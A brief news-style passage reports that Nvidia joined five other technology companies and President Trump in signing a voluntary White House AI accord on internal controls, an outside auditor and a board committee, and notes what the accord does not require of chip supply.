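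On 29 September, Nvidia joined five other technology companies and President Trump in signing a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of those commitments would require Nvidia to withhold chips from an unsafe developer, or give developers a way to appeal if Nvidia refused to supply them.
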